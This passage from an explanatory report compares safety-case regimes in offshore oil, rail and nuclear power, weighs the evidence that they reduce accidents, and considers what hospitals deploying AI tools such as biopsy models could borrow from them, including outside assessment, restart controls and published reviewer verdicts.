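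Close passes are useful because deaths are too rare to show quickly whether a company's cars are safe. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to be fairly confident that its cars were no worse. A fleet that drove 100,000 miles a day would take almost seven years to cover that distance, and the company would probably have changed the software many times by then. But a car can measure its distance from a cyclist immediately, whereas a pathology laboratory may never learn that its tool missed a cancer.

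Developers of general-purpose AI models have a harder time defining the setting. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain that the setting will often be a release to many users who can ask for almost anything. Their example safety case therefore relies on limits to what the model can do instead of limits on its use. In it, they argue that the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, allow a margin for later improvements, and require a new safety case once the model exceeds that margin. Lee and colleagues add that people may discover what a model can do only after its release, which is another reason for a hospital to limit such a model to a few tasks.

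### Do safety case regimes reduce accidents?

HSE officially considers the offshore regime effective, but the evidence is thin. Burger surveyed companies, workers' safety representatives and HSE inspectors, and asked whether a safety case is the most effective way to control major accident hazards. Of the 49 people who answered, 45 agreed. One company respondent strongly disagreed and credited the whole safety management system, "not just one safety case that few people read". Most respondents had experience of the regime, so their opinions were informed, but they also had a stake in it. The survey did not compare accident rates with and without safety cases.

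No UK installation has had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since the regime began in 1993. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the regime works. If such disasters had previously happened once every 25 years on average, there would be about a one-in-four chance of none in the next 33 years even if nothing had improved. The industry also changed in other ways after Piper Alpha. For instance, companies fitted emergency valves to pipelines, and HSE took over regulation from the government department that promoted oil production.

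Smaller incidents happen more often, so they might provide better statistics, but the regime does not guarantee steady progress on those either. HSE's *Process safety leadership findings of Energy Division inspection programme* (2025) says that HSE warned the industry in 2018 that its safety performance was stagnating. All the installations had safety cases by then, and the Nimrod aircraft that caught fire in 2006 also had one.

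Train operators stopped writing full safety cases in 2006, and passenger deaths in train crashes remained rare in the years that followed. This before-and-after comparison is rough, because recently installed equipment on the rail network automatically stopped many trains that passed a red signal, which could have hidden any harm from the change. The operators also still had to show the regulator how they managed safety.

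Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but this is only opinion. There is better evidence that a strong reviewer finds faults in the documents. For example, ONR's specialists found serious gaps in EDF's review of Sizewell B, though nobody can say whether closing them will prevent an accident.

### How hospitals differ

The most obvious difference is that no regulator accepts or rejects a hospital's deployment safety case. The hospital approves its own, and an outside body is unlikely to look at it before something goes wrong. Hospitals also lack a paid body of independent assessors. Offshore companies pay for the regulator's time, whereas a hospital would have to pay an outside assessor from its own budget. Patient Safety Learning's *Changing the patient safety mindset* contrasts the mandatory regimes in other industries with the NHS's approach,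 which focuses narrowly on technology and has limited organisational support.

Nuclear operators also control their sites more tightly than hospitals can. Over 1,000 temporary contractors work on a shutdown at Sizewell B, and EDF makes them complete its training before giving them site passes. A hospital may depend on a manufacturer, a cloud company and the developer of an underlying AI model, none of which has to follow the hospital's procedures.

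Nuclear plants are few and last for decades. Sizewell B, for example, started generating in 1995, and a ten-yearly review can cover a plant that has changed fairly little. The average NHS trust has more than 100 digital tools. An AI tool could go through several versions in a year, so a review like Sizewell B's would be out of date long before it was finished.

Hospitals have some advantages, though. They see outcomes often, so a laboratory with 20 prostate cancers a month will usually have some evidence within a year or two if its tool gets much worse. Meltdowns are too rare for a nuclear operator to learn this way. Clinicians can also catch many errors before they harm a patient, although they seem better at catching false alarms than missed cancers. And a hospital can learn from others that use the same tool, whereas Sizewell B is the only reactor of its type in the UK.

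Suspending a biopsy tool is also much less disruptive than shutting a power station. If pathologists can still report without the AI, the hospital loses some speed and perhaps some accuracy. It can therefore suspend a tool on weaker evidence than ONR would need to shut a reactor.

### What a hospital could borrow

Formal acceptance by a regulator would be the most expensive feature to copy. Assessing the 14,747 deployments that NHS organisations reported would cost about £120 million at the offshore regulator's rate of £8,000 per case, or £24 million a year over a five-year cycle. Assessing only the riskiest tenth would cost £2.4 million a year. These figures exclude the hospitals' own work, and most of the safety cases don't exist yet. Acceptance could also encourage hospitals to write their safety cases for the regulator, as Fingleton says nuclear companies do. A sensible first step would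 be to try it on a few tools that can contribute directly to a missed diagnosis or a wrong treatment.

The railways' rule on significant changes looks like a better fit for most AI tools. A hospital could use the same criteria to decide which updates need an outside assessor. An assessor might need three days to review a new version of a biopsy model, which would cost £2,400 at an assumed £800 a day. A hospital could save money by swapping assessors with a neighbouring trust, as long as neither was lenient with the other.

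The nuclear industry's three levels of review would mainly take staff time. For example, a hospital with 40 AI tools that spent half a day a year checking each one and five days fully reviewing each one every five years would need 60 days a year. Reviewing ten significant changes a year, at two days each, would bring the total to 80 days, more than a quarter of the time that the average trust's clinical safety officers have for all its digital tools. The hospital would have to hire more staff, check its low-risk tools less often, or use fewer tools.

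Hospitals could copy ONR's control over restarts for almost nothing. After a planned change, the AI would stay off until the clinical safety officer agreed to turn it back on. At the invented hospital with the blurred slides, pathologists would have read slides from the new scanner without AI until someone had tested the AI with that scanner. The test might well have revealed the blurring.

Hospitals could also follow ONR in publishing the reviewer's verdict even when the safety case stays private. An assessor could write two pages on what they checked, what they found inadequate and when the hospital must fix it. Patients would learn more from this than from a statement that the hospital has a safety case, and the manufacturer would not have to reveal its design. The assessor should also report which earlier problems remain unsolved, since Sizewell B's unfinished improvements became known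 only because ONR went back and checked.
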